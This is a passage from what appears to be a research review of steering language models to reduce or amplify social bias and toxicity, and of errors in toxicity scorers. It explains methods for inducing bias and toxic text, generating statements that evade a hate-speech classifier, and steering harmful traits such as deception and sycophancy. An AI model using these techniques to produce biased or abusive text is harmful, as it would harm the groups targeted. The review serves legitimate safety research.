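Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, tried to control regard for two groups at once. They used a program to search for triggers, which are optimised strings like those in the PPLM tests, and put them in front of the prompt. A trigger changes only the input, so this method is closer to prompting than to steering in the narrow sense. But Sheng and colleagues note that other control methods could use the same optimisation objectives.

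They start from sample texts with negative, neutral or positive regard. Write F(r, g) for the total log probability that the model gives to the samples with regard r after prompts about group g. To reduce bias between groups A and B, the search maximises

F(neutral, A) + F(positive, A) + F(neutral, B) + F(positive, B) − F(negative, A) − F(negative, B)

One objective makes negative text less likely for both groups. It does not target the gap between them, so any narrowing of that gap is a side effect. The other induces bias by favouring negative text about one group and positive text about the other, while penalising the reverse.

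Sheng and colleagues tested the smallest GPT-2 on three pairs of groups: men and women, Black and White people, and gay and straight people. They compared four conditions:

- no trigger
- a trigger that reduces negative regard for both groups
- a trigger that strengthens the model's existing bias
- a trigger that pushes the bias the opposite way

A regard classifier labelled 1,000 generated samples for each group and condition by taking the majority vote of three models. It was 92% accurate on the development data and 80% on the test data.

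For all three pairs, the mitigation trigger narrowed the gap in negative regard, the second kind of trigger widened it and the third reversed it. The size of the effect varied a lot between pairs. For example, making the model more negative about White people than Black people was harder than making it more negative about straight people than gay people. Sheng and colleagues suspect that the model's existing biases partly explain such differences.

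Human annotators labelled 2,400 of the samples and found similar patterns. Their average regard scores for each group and condition correlated with the classifier's at 0.69. The classifier labelled too many texts negative, since annotators agreed with only 69% of its negative labels. This would distort the comparison between groups if it happened more often for some groups than for others, but Sheng and colleagues did not report the classifier's errors by group.

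The text stayed grammatical, with average ratings between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 5 in all conditions. But the topics changed. With the mitigation trigger for race, the model wrote a lot about photography and nature. Part of the improvement may therefore come from switching to topics that give little reason to portray a group negatively.

Sheng and colleagues also tested the chatbot model DialoGPT by asking it questions about people with names typical of Black or White women or men. Regard scores range from −1 to 1.

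| Names in the question | Average regard, no trigger | Average regard, mitigation trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| White | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Female | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Male | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The racial gap also fell for names not used in the search, from 0.08 to 0.02. A trigger optimised with names from only one group could also help other groups, though less.

The original gaps are less certain than Sheng and colleagues suggest. They divided the names at random 100 times, and the gaps had a standard deviation of 0.03. The racial gap of 0.07 is a little over two standard deviations, which is fairly good evidence, but the gender gap of 0.04 is only a little over one and could easily be chance. Their z-scores, 22.7 and 12.2, are about ten times too large, apparently because the calculation used the standard error of the average over the 100 splits. The rise in regard for everyone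 is much larger than either gap.

### When reducing one bias changes another

GPT-2 and DialoGPT are now old models, and later studies have mostly steered activations. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Durmus and colleagues steered 29 sparse-autoencoder features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model released that year. They measured social bias with BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. One question describes a meeting between a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old and asks who forgot about it. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is that it can't be determined, and a model that keeps choosing the older person shows age bias.

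Steering any of the 29 features in either direction left accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, roughly level between −5 and 5 on the study's scale. Outside this range, accuracy fell sharply.

Within the safe range, some features changed seemingly unrelated biases. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The label is based on the kind of text in which the feature is active, which was a poor guide to the feature's effect. Similarly, a feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigrants taking jobs.

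Raising either of two other features, "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance", tended to lower the bias scores in all nine BBQ categories, so reducing one bias doesn't have to increase another. Raising "multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% without reducing accuracy on BBQ. Raising "neutrality and impartiality" reduced accuracy slightly.

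Prompting, like steering, can have side effects. Durmus et al. (2024) report in the *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* that instructions about abortion also changed the model's answers about immigration. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when told to be generally in favour of abortion rights and 51% of the time when told to be generally against abortion.

The broadest test of such trade-offs is *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025), which applied four methods to ten models. It targeted gender, race, religion or profession bias, and measured all four each time. Two of the methods steer activations by estimating a direction from pairs such as "He is" and "She is" and removing the activations' component along it. One does this at a single layer and the other at the last five. The third edits the model's parameters,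 and the fourth adds an instruction to the prompt.

The test, StereoSet, gives a model a sentence about someone and compares the probabilities of a stereotyped continuation, an anti-stereotyped one and an irrelevant one. The combined score is

C × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

where C is the percentage of examples in which the model prefers a relevant continuation to the irrelevant one, and S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. A model with C = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. With S = 50, it would score 90.

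The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of experiments. Scores for other biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of the comparisons. Targeting race, for instance, lowered the average score for race by 1.70 points and for profession by 3.20.

These figures support the warning about side effects, but they don't show that stereotyping increased in 31.5% of cases, because the combined score also falls when a model becomes less coherent. Average coherence fell for seven of the ten models. The religion test has only 78 examples, so one changed answer moves its percentages by more than a point.

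The two steering methods did badly even at their main task. They reduced the preference for stereotypes in 35% and 42.5% of runs, while an intervention with random effects would do so in about half. Parameter editing reduced it in 72.5%. A likely reason is that the difference between "He is" and "She is" represents gender itself rather than a stereotype about it.

### Fewer stereotypes or fewer answers

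Vectors built from examples of stereotyped answers have done better. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) built one vector for each of eight biases from 300 pairs of BBQ questions with different answers. They tested the vectors on Mistral 7B Instruct using BBQ, StereoSet and CLEAR-Bias, which is a set of prompts designed to provoke stereotyped answers. The table shows averages over the biases in each test, and higher scores are better.

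| Test | Unsteered | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 52.1 | 61.1 | 58.4 | 65.0 |
| CLEAR-Bias | 68.5 | 73.7 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| StereoSet | 70.6 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| MMLU | 50.7 | 34.4 | 27.3 | 46.8 |

Steering performed best on two of the three bias tests and did the least damage to general knowledge. It barely helped on StereoSet, where the religion score fell from 87.6 to 83.5. Siddique and colleagues left testing how each vector affects other biases to future work. They tried negative strengths only while tuning the method, though they warned that people could use steering to make models more biased.

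The improvement on BBQ has two possible explanations. In half of the questions, the right answer is that the text doesn't say, so a model can improve either by relying less on stereotypes or by declining to answer more often. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, separate the two. They show that BBQ's bias score for these ambiguous questions equals

A × (2P − 1)

where A is the share of questions in which the model names a person or group, and P is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. If A falls, the score moves toward zero even if P stays the same.

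Steering Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, on questions about religion lowered its bias score slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072, but only because the model answered fewer questions. The share it answered (A) fell from 84.5% to 48.5%. Solving for P shows that stereotyped answers rose from about 54% to 57% of the answers it gave.

Steering lowered the bias score for ambiguous questions in all 11 categories. For questions where the text gives the answer, the bias score leaves out refusals to choose. On these questions, steering lowered the score in eight categories, raised it for age and religion, and left it unchanged for disability. Steering also made the model decline questions it should have answered. In a six-category test, 20.8% of its answers to questions with a stated answer changed to "unknown". For religion, 83.2% changed, and accuracy fell from 48.4% to 8.4%.

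Li and colleagues describe this configuration as a stress test. The steering was strong enough to raise Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity from 11.6 to 57.4, so the model was degraded overall. Changes in how often the model answered accounted for more than half of the improvement in only 17% of 99 configurations. On Llama-3.2-3B, steering hardly changed the answer rate and lowered the bias score for questions with a stated answer in all six categories tested. A lower BBQ score can therefore reflect a real reduction in stereotyping, but confirming this requires checking the answer rate.

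Li and colleagues computed how each activation affects the logits of the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers, and built a steering direction from the difference. On Qwen, this direction reduced stereotyped answers four times as much as the usual vector did and changed the rate of "unknown" answers one-fourteenth as much. On Llama-3.2-3B, however, the usual vector reduced stereotyping and the new one slightly increased it. In a separate comparison on questions about age, a one-line instruction reduced Qwen's preference for stereotypes while the usual vector increased it, so the advantage of steering over prompting that Siddique and colleagues found may not hold in general.

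### Hiding the group from the model

Another approach is to remove information about the group so that the model treats everyone alike. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this on hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, and measured bias directly as the difference in how often each group got an interview.

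Instructions against discrimination kept racial and gender gaps small in a simple hiring test but failed once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. Adding a description of Meta's company culture raised Mistral Small 24B's racial gap from 2% to 11%. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks found a direction u for race and another for gender at each layer. Along each direction, they moved the activations v to a neutral point:

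v′ = v − (v · u − b) · u

Here u has length 1, v · u is the position of the activations along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are at 6 and 2, b is 4. Résumés at 5.5 and 2.5 both move to 4, and the rest of their activations stays the same. Setting the position to zero, as ordinary removal does, would put both résumés well outside the normal range. In early trials, zeroing the position left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

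Moving to the midpoint reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every setting and usually to below 1%. Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using explicit signs of race and gender in a separate, synthetic dataset, but the method also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network. MMLU accuracy fell by less than half a point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Gemma-3. Karvonen and Marks neutralised race and gender together and did not test whether other biases changed.

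Hiding the group suits hiring decisions, where race and gender should make no difference. It suits writing less well, since a biography of a woman has to use the right pronouns. Removal can also backfire. In *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), Qwen models recommended books and films, and the differences between the recommendations grew after the researchers removed the gender direction. The researchers used ordinary removal rather than a midpoint, and applied it only while the model processed the prompt, which may partly explain the contrast with the hiring results.

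A model can make equal decisions about two social groups and still encode the difference between them internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or White name. The model approved both groups at equal rates, but its activations for the two versions grew further apart through most of the network. Amplifying this difference at certain layers reversed nearly all the decisions they tested this way.

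Steering in both racial directions had very unequal effects. Pushing the activations toward one group's average changed many decisions, while the opposite push on the other group's applications changed few. In Qwen2.5, the imbalance was reversed. A developer therefore can't assume that a vector will work equally well with its sign reversed. The pushes were many times larger than the difference a name normally makes, so the experiment doesn't mean that ordinary applications are at risk of having their decisions reversed this way.

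### From multiple choice to free text

Most of these later results concern choices between given answers, but portrayal also includes what a model writes without options to choose from. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) directly tests whether the effect carries over. The researchers learned vectors from multiple-choice questions on ten social-bias tasks, then removed the options and asked for short answers. Scores were lower than with multiple choice, but steering still improved them across the ten tasks for both models tested. This is encouraging, though descriptions of people can't be marked correct or incorrect the way short answers can.

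For other traits, the effect carries over to free text less reliably. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares multiple-choice and free-text results for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal and hallucination. In free text, the average sycophancy score was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering, as intended. The refusal score fell from 2.62 to 2.25 with negative steering, but positive steering also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Multiple-choice tests alone would not have revealed the problems with refusal and hallucination.

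There is less published evidence that steering can make free text more biased. Sheng and colleagues showed that it can for regard on GPT-2. Tripathy and Buckmann's models could only approve or deny a loan. Durmus et al. at Anthropic steered bias scores up as well as down, but only on multiple-choice questions. They also give a few samples of free text, in which Claude 3 Sonnet completes a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, the model gave several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". With the "gender bias awareness" feature at 5, it used only "she" and added that nursing has historically been dominated by women but has many men too. At 12, far outside the safe range, its completion left out the nurse and discussed the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

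## What happens when harmful attributes are turned up

Researchers can reverse nearly every suppression formula, for instance by changing the sign of α or swapping GeDi's two labels, but few have measured how this affects toxicity. Liu and colleagues reversed DExperts only for sentiment, Dong and colleagues found that reversing their method had little effect, and Sheng and colleagues worsened portrayals of social groups only on GPT-2. The most informative measurements of rising toxicity are from 2026.

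### Why amplification and suppression differ

Steering toward toxic text can have a very different effect from steering away from it with equal strength, depending on how common toxic text was to begin with. Suppose steering adds a constant to the logits of all toxic tokens, which multiplies the odds of a toxic token, p/(1 − p), by a fixed factor. The table shows the effect of a factor of 10 in each direction.

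| Chance of a toxic token, unsteered | Odds divided by 10 | Odds multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4% | 71% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

When a harmful token starts with a 2% chance of appearing, amplification looks much more powerful than suppression, even though the push is equally strong. When the starting chance is 0.01%, a test on a few hundred tokens would probably miss both effects, and raising the chance to 50% would require multiplying the odds by about 10,000. Safety training lowers the starting chance, so it also makes amplification harder.

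Strong steering tends to damage the text. Amplification also has to keep the toxic text readable, while suppression only has to avoid toxic text, so amplification probably depends more on good examples.

### Toxicity in both directions

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They computed a steering vector for each property from 100 pairs of contrasting texts, then had the models summarise chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The table shows average scores for the smallest Llama model on news articles.

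| Condition | Sentiment (−1 to 1) | Toxicity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong steering down | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Moderate steering down | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Neutral prompt, no steering | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Prompt encouraging the property | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Moderate steering up | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Strong steering up | 0.79 | 0.10 |

Steering shifted sentiment in both directions. Toxicity was already too low to fall further, and it rose only under strong steering, which also degraded the text. Across the models, strong steering toward toxicity often turned summaries into repeated toxic words. Toxicity scorers give such repetition high scores, so the scores overstate how much readable abuse steering can produce.

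Steering worked better when the prompt also asked for the same property. In Llama 3B, moderate steering strengths raised toxicity sharply only with such a prompt, and the text stayed at least partly coherent. Larger models also stayed coherent under steering that made smaller models incoherent, so incoherence may limit amplification less in larger models.

Braun and colleagues attribute the resistance to safety training. That is plausible, but summaries of news and scientific papers rarely contain insults, so the task may also have kept toxicity low. Comparing versions of the same model with and without safety training would help separate the two explanations.

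In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) also tested both directions on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Their method gives more weight to the examples that best express toxicity. To find them, it estimates how much training on each example would raise the model's preference for toxic completions over harmless ones, while changing its other predictions as little as possible.

The weighting improved both suppression and amplification in most settings. In one comparison, the unweighted method lowered Gemma's toxicity from 0.344 to 0.095 according to a Llama 3 judge, and the weighted version lowered it to 0.018. The generated text's perplexity hardly changed, at 27.1 without steering and 27.6 with the weighted version. With amplification, perplexity rose steadily as steering became stronger. One weighted variant amplified toxicity strongly in both models, but only with very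 high perplexity.

Adding harmless concepts can damage a model just as much. When Dixon and colleagues used that variant to make Gemma write about everyday things such as churches and flowers, perplexity rose from 6.6 to 32.3 and accuracy on MMLU fell from 54.9% to 26.7%, about the level of random guessing. Suppressing toxicity with the same variant lowered accuracy only to 43.8%. So a conflict with safety training can't explain all the damage from amplification.

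### Hallucination and other harmful traits

Bas and Novak (2025) made the broadest comparison of traits in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, also released as *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours in five categories: personality traits, harmful traits such as deception and sycophancy, stock characters such as pirates, public figures, and formatting rules. They built each steering vector from 200 examples and tested each behaviour on 1,000 prompts. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, its coherence, and its relevance to the question. For comparison, Bas and Novak also prompted the model to adopt each behaviour.

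| Category | Average trait score, steering | Average trait score, prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Harmful traits | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The most striking result is for hallucination, where steering scored over 60 points higher than prompting. The comparison is with prompting, not with the unsteered model, so part of the gap may arise because models are bad at making things up on request.

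Some of the hallucination may also be a side effect of steering making the text less coherent and relevant. Across all behaviours, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and relevance averaged 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting. A model that produces incoherent, off-topic text is likely to make false statements whatever the vector represents. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, hallucination rose whichever way the researchers steered.

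Across harmful traits, steering beat prompting by only 1.9 points on average, so a 60-point gain for one trait implies losses for others. Psychopathy, for example, scored lower with steering than with prompting.

Steering had mixed results on formatting. It could produce double spacing, but it often did worse than prompting when the target was capital letters. Bas and Novak suggest that harmful traits are general tendencies which a model already represents internally, while many formatting rules require planning. This fits how steering works, because a constant vector pushes every token the same way. That suits a general tendency toward flattery, but a rule that every sentence must start with a vowel matters only at certain points.

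However, a separate test of steering strength complicates the claim that harmful traits are easier to steer than formatting. Formatting rules and stock characters reached the highest peak scores, while scores for harmful traits peaked lower and began to fall at lower steering strengths. These results can both be true if prompting is already good at formatting and bad at producing some harmful traits, because steering would then improve more on prompting for harmful traits even though it controls them less well.

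The quality of a vector was hard to judge in advance, since the gap between the positive and negative examples used to build it had almost no correlation with its success (r = −0.045). Using more examples helped. For a vegan persona, vectors built from larger sets could be applied more strongly before the text became incoherent.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that some steering vectors derived from one narrow task cause harmful behaviour across many unrelated tasks. The paper does not name toxic language among the behaviours, so it is only indirect evidence about amplifying toxicity.

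### ToxiGen and hate-speech detection

Researchers also generate toxic text deliberately, usually to train systems that detect or remove it. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) created *ToxiGen* to improve hate-speech detectors, many of which flagged harmless sentences for mentioning a minority group and missed hateful ones that contained no slurs. They had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 groups, half intended as toxic and half as harmless. Only 1.8% of the statements contain swear words or slurs.

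Most of the dataset involved no steering. Hartvigsen and colleagues showed GPT-3 a few example sentences about a group and let it write another in the same style. This produced 260,012 statements. The other 14,174 came from a steering method called ALICE, which builds several candidate sentences at once and keeps those with the highest score:

λ_L · log p(next token) + λ_C · log p(class)

The first probability comes from GPT-3 and the second from HateBERT, an existing hate-speech classifier. The two weights set how much each counts. ALICE favoured text that HateBERT classified as harmless when the examples were toxic, and as toxic when they were harmless. The aim was to find sentences that HateBERT misclassifies.

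Steering toward the toxic class raised a classifier's toxicity score but did not clearly make the text more toxic to human readers. In a test on 63 harmless prompts, annotators rated all but 5 of the steered statements as non-toxic, compared with all but 3 of the unsteered ones. In a larger sample with unmatched prompts, the exceptions made up 6.8% of steered statements and 10.0% of unsteered ones.

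The suppression results are also inconsistent. On 62 matched toxic prompts, steering lowered the average human rating from 3.75 to 2.97 out of 5. But in the larger sample, annotators rated 66.9% of steered statements from toxic prompts as toxic, compared with 57.9% of unsteered ones. Steering also made toxic statements harder to detect in that sample, where HateBERT missed 59.0% of them, compared with 26.9% without steering.

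The dataset was still useful for training detectors. The table shows the AUROC of two classifiers on human-written text, before and after training on equal numbers of steered and unsteered statements.

| Test set | HateBERT, before | HateBERT, after | ToxDectRoBERTa, before | ToxDectRoBERTa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialBiasFrames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| ImplicitHateCorpus | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
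| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Steering accounts for only part of the improvement. With equal amounts of data, HateBERT performed about as well on two test sets when trained on unsteered statements as when trained on steered ones, and it did better on DynaHate with unsteered statements (0.59 against 0.54). ToxDectRoBERTa did slightly better with steered statements on all three test sets. Combining both kinds usually worked best, but the combined set was twice as large.

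### Synthetic abuse as training data

A detoxifier is a model that rewrites rude sentences politely. Training one usually takes pairs of toxic and neutral sentences with the same meaning, which are expensive to collect. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) tested whether models could write the toxic half. They altered the activations of five Llama 3, Qwen3 and Cogito models so that the models would produce toxic text, and used them to make neutral sentences and negative film reviews abusive. They then trained the same small model on each set of pairs and tested it on toxic sentences written by people.

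Training on human data gave better results than training on synthetic data in every comparison. The joint score, which combines politeness, preserved meaning and fluency, was 0.481 for the model trained on human data. It was between 0.428 and 0.459 for models trained on toxic versions of neutral sentences, and between 0.322 and 0.362 for those trained on toxic film reviews. The best score with synthetic data was therefore less than 5% below the score with human data.

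Pletenev and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the synthetic data. The human data contained 390 different insults, while the synthetic sets contained between 293 and 386. In one set, Qwen3 32B used its most common swear word 15,413 times, compared with 6,080 times for the most common one in the human data.

The choice of source text probably mattered more than the number of insults. The set made from film reviews had 386 insults and was almost as varied as the human data, but it led to a score of only 0.338, while a set made from neutral sentences had 293 and led to 0.451. Models trained on toxic reviews preserved meaning much less well.

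An earlier project from the same group did the reverse, using models to write neutral versions of toxic sentences written by people. According to Pletenev and colleagues, this can work about as well as fully human data. Convincing abuse seems harder for these models to write than polite text, but further training may help. *ToxiLab* (2024) tested six open models, now outdated, on five datasets and found that fine-tuning made their synthetic toxic text more reliable and diverse.

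*ConVAWG* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives probably the clearest example of steering that makes readable text more toxic. Its dataset is for research on abuse that develops over many conversations, such as stalking and coercive control, where privacy rules limit access to real messages. It contains 6,171 invented dialogues in 200 scenarios. The system first writes the dialogues, then uses activation steering to make selected messages from the abuser more toxic, steering more strongly as a scenario escalates.

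Steering raised the average Detoxify score from 0.038 to 0.144, while three language models' ratings of dialogue quality hardly changed. Human annotators rated the full dataset 4.62 out of 5 on average for qualities such as coherence and realism. The steered messages may have held up better than the summaries in Braun and colleagues' test because they are short and belong to someone the story already presents as abusive. Lyu and colleagues also prompted for toxic wording, and combining prompts with steering worked best for summaries too. They left the prompts and steering vectors out of the public release.

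### Simulating hostile readings

Readers may see unintended hostility in a sentence, especially out of context. In *Mimicking How Humans Interpret Out-of-Context Sentences Through Controlled Toxicity Decoding*, Trusca and Allein (2025) tried to generate the range of meanings people might read into a sentence, using 2,018 Reddit sentences with 9,851 human-written interpretations. The interpretations of mild sentences were similarly mild, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in toxicity score, compared with 0.23 for the most toxic sentences. Readers therefore differed mainly over text that was already hostile.

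The method steers in both directions within a single text. If the interpretation so far is less toxic than the original sentence, each candidate token's log probability changes to

log p(token) + λ · toxicity(token)

When the method generates several interpretations of a sentence, it alternates between toxicity targets above and below the sentence's own score. If the sentence scores 0.4 and the first interpretation scores 0.3, the next target is 0.5. If the first interpretation is more toxic than the sentence, the next target is below the sentence's score. Setting a low target instead produces a milder paraphrase.

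The control strength λ is 1/(100 × target toxicity), so control weakens as the target rises, giving toxic sentences more freedom. At a target of 0.01, λ is 1 and a fully toxic token becomes up to 2.7 times as likely before rescaling. At a target of 0.5, λ is 0.02 and the same token becomes at most 2% more likely. The method therefore has very little control over highly toxic sentences, whose interpretations vary most.

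Trusca and Allein tested the method on three older models, BART, T5 and LLaMA 7B. The generated interpretations became closer in meaning to the human ones, and LLaMA's score on COMET, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, rose from 86.2 to 91.1. But the correlation between the toxicity of generated and human interpretations rose only from 0.41 to 0.43 for LLaMA, and by 0.03 and 0.06 for the other two. These changes are much smaller than the reported standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6, so they are little evidence that steered models reproduce hostile readings better than unsteered ones.

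## What toxicity scorers get wrong, and who bears the cost

Most of the results so far depend on a toxicity scorer, and many depend on one both to steer the text and to grade it. A scorer's mistakes therefore affect both what a steered model writes and how well the steering seems to work. These mistakes also affect some groups more than others, because scorers tend to rate harmless text as toxic when it mentions gay people or Muslims, or when its author writes in African-American English.

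### From rated comments to a score

A scorer learns from online comments that people have rated. Welbl and colleagues trained theirs on the share of raters who called each comment toxic, using a loss known as cross-entropy:

L = −[t · log s + (1 − t) · log(1 − s)]

Here t is the share of raters who call a comment toxic, and s is the score. If 3 out of 10 raters do, the loss is lowest at s = 0.3. The score therefore estimates how many readers would object, not how strongly. A mild insult that everyone recognises should score close to 1, while a vicious remark in coded language that only half of readers understand should score about 0.5. According to Perspective API's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, a score of 0.8 likewise means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic.

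Some training sets don't record how much annotators disagreed. In a collection of Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw annotated, each label is 0 or 1 depending on the majority of annotators, according to TensorFlow, which distributes a copy. A comment that 6 out of 10 annotators call toxic therefore gets the same label as one that all 10 call toxic. Disagreement is normal. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way on 85% of comments.

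The scores may not be accurate as probabilities either. Welbl and colleagues describe Perspective API's scores as calibrated, meaning that about 80% of texts scored 0.8 should be toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls them uncalibrated, because Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless. Both descriptions can be partly right. On a balanced dataset, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the text is toxic. If only 1 text in 100 is toxic, which is much closer to what a well-behaved language model produces, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%.

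### How optimisation exploits a scorer's errors

Suppose a model writes 1,000 continuations and a filter deletes every one that a scorer flags. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Type of text | Written | Flagged and deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless, mentions gay people | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Other harmless text | 850 | 8 | 842 |

The scorer now flags none of the remaining 902 texts, although 20 of them (2.2%) are toxic. Deletion removed 20% of the harmless texts that mention gay people and 1% of other harmless texts. Steering can go further than deletion because it raises the probability of any wording that lowers the score, including insults the scorer doesn't recognise. Stronger steering makes the outcome depend more on the scorer's errors.

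The scorer's flags are also less likely to be correct when fewer of the texts are toxic. In the example, 80 of the 98 flagged texts are toxic. If another method had already prevented 95 of the 100 toxic texts, the scorer would flag about 4 toxic texts and the same 18 harmless ones, so 82% of its flags would be false positives even though the scorer hadn't changed.

### False positives after detoxification

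Welbl and colleagues found this pattern in a 1.4-billion-parameter language model they trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. They tried three interventions. The first was to remove pages that Perspective API scored above a threshold and train new models on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, kept only 22% of the pages. The second was the generate-and-filter method, which picks from up to four continuations. They selected continuations with their own classifier to avoid using Perspective API for both selection and evaluation. The third was PPLM.

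| Intervention | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Generate and filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Both kinds of filtering | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Choosing among at most four ordinary continuations worked much better than PPLM, even though PPLM computes gradients for every token. Adding PPLM to the two filters made no visible difference on either kind of prompt. A plain filter that uses a similar amount of compute is therefore a strong alternative to any steering method.

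Welbl and colleagues had people rate 300 continuations for each setting, with at least three raters per text. High scores are rare after detoxification, so they oversampled high-scoring texts and weighted the results to correct for this. The raters confirmed that the interventions reduced toxicity. Their ratings differed from Perspective API's scores mainly on texts scored above 0.75. After strong detoxification, most of these were false positives, and the problem grew with the strength of the intervention. The evidence for the combination of all three methods is limited, since only three of the rated texts scored above 0.75.

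Some of the errors are hard to explain. Perspective API gave a score of 0.90 to a description of a beer with a hint of fennel pollen and 0.95 to an advertisement for lessons on the double bass and bassoon. Others follow a pattern involving the word "gay", which appeared in 0.7% of the original model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. It appeared in 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and the rest unclear. The check was rough, but it suggests that a third or more of such flags may be wrong.

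Human ratings are a better measure of toxicity than automated scores, but they don't settle every case. The raters agreed only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and they had no clear rule for rating neutral reports of crimes or text that is rude toward hateful groups.

### Damage to text about and by minorities

Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. With the strictest filter, its overall loss (the logarithm of perplexity) was about the same as that of an unfiltered model less than a third its size. The loss rose by 7% on pages with a toxicity score below 0.1 and by 34% on pages that scored 0.5 or more.

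The damage from filtering extended beyond abusive text to Wikipedia sentences about people. The original model predicted sentences about female and male actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it predicted both worse, especially those about female actors. The loss also rose more for sentences about Asian, African and Hispanic Americans than for those about European Americans. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group in the test before filtering and the largest increase after it, so filtering can create a new disadvantage.

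The thresholds in this experiment were extreme. Welbl and colleagues point out that moderators should use thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9, while the ones in this experiment also removed pages whose toxicity scores were uncertain. A less strict filter would probably do less damage, but it would also remove less toxicity.

Welbl and colleagues compared tweets in African-American English with tweets in White-aligned English, the varieties associated with White Americans. Perspective API scored 27.9% of the first group above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the second. They then used the tweets as prompts. In the table, the automatic figures are toxicity probabilities and the human figures are the average share of raters who found a continuation toxic, so the figures are comparable only between dialects.

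| Measure | African-American English prompts | White-aligned English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, original model | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Perspective API, strictest training filter | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Human raters, original model | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Human raters, strictest training filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The scorer rates the model's text as more toxic after African-American English prompts, both before and after filtering. Human raters saw no clear difference. With only 100 samples per setting, they could have missed a moderate gap, but the scorer's much larger gap is probably partly scorer error.

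### How a small average loss can hide a large bias

It would be convenient to check for such damage by measuring the loss on text about each group. Welbl and colleagues prove that this can fail badly. Consider a filter that accepts each generated text x with probability c(x) and tries again whenever it rejects one. The filtered model produces x with probability

P′(x) = P(x) · c(x) / Z

where P(x) is the original probability and Z is the average acceptance rate. Z can't exceed 1, so dividing by it never lowers the result. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, then P′(x) ≥ ε · P(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives

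increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

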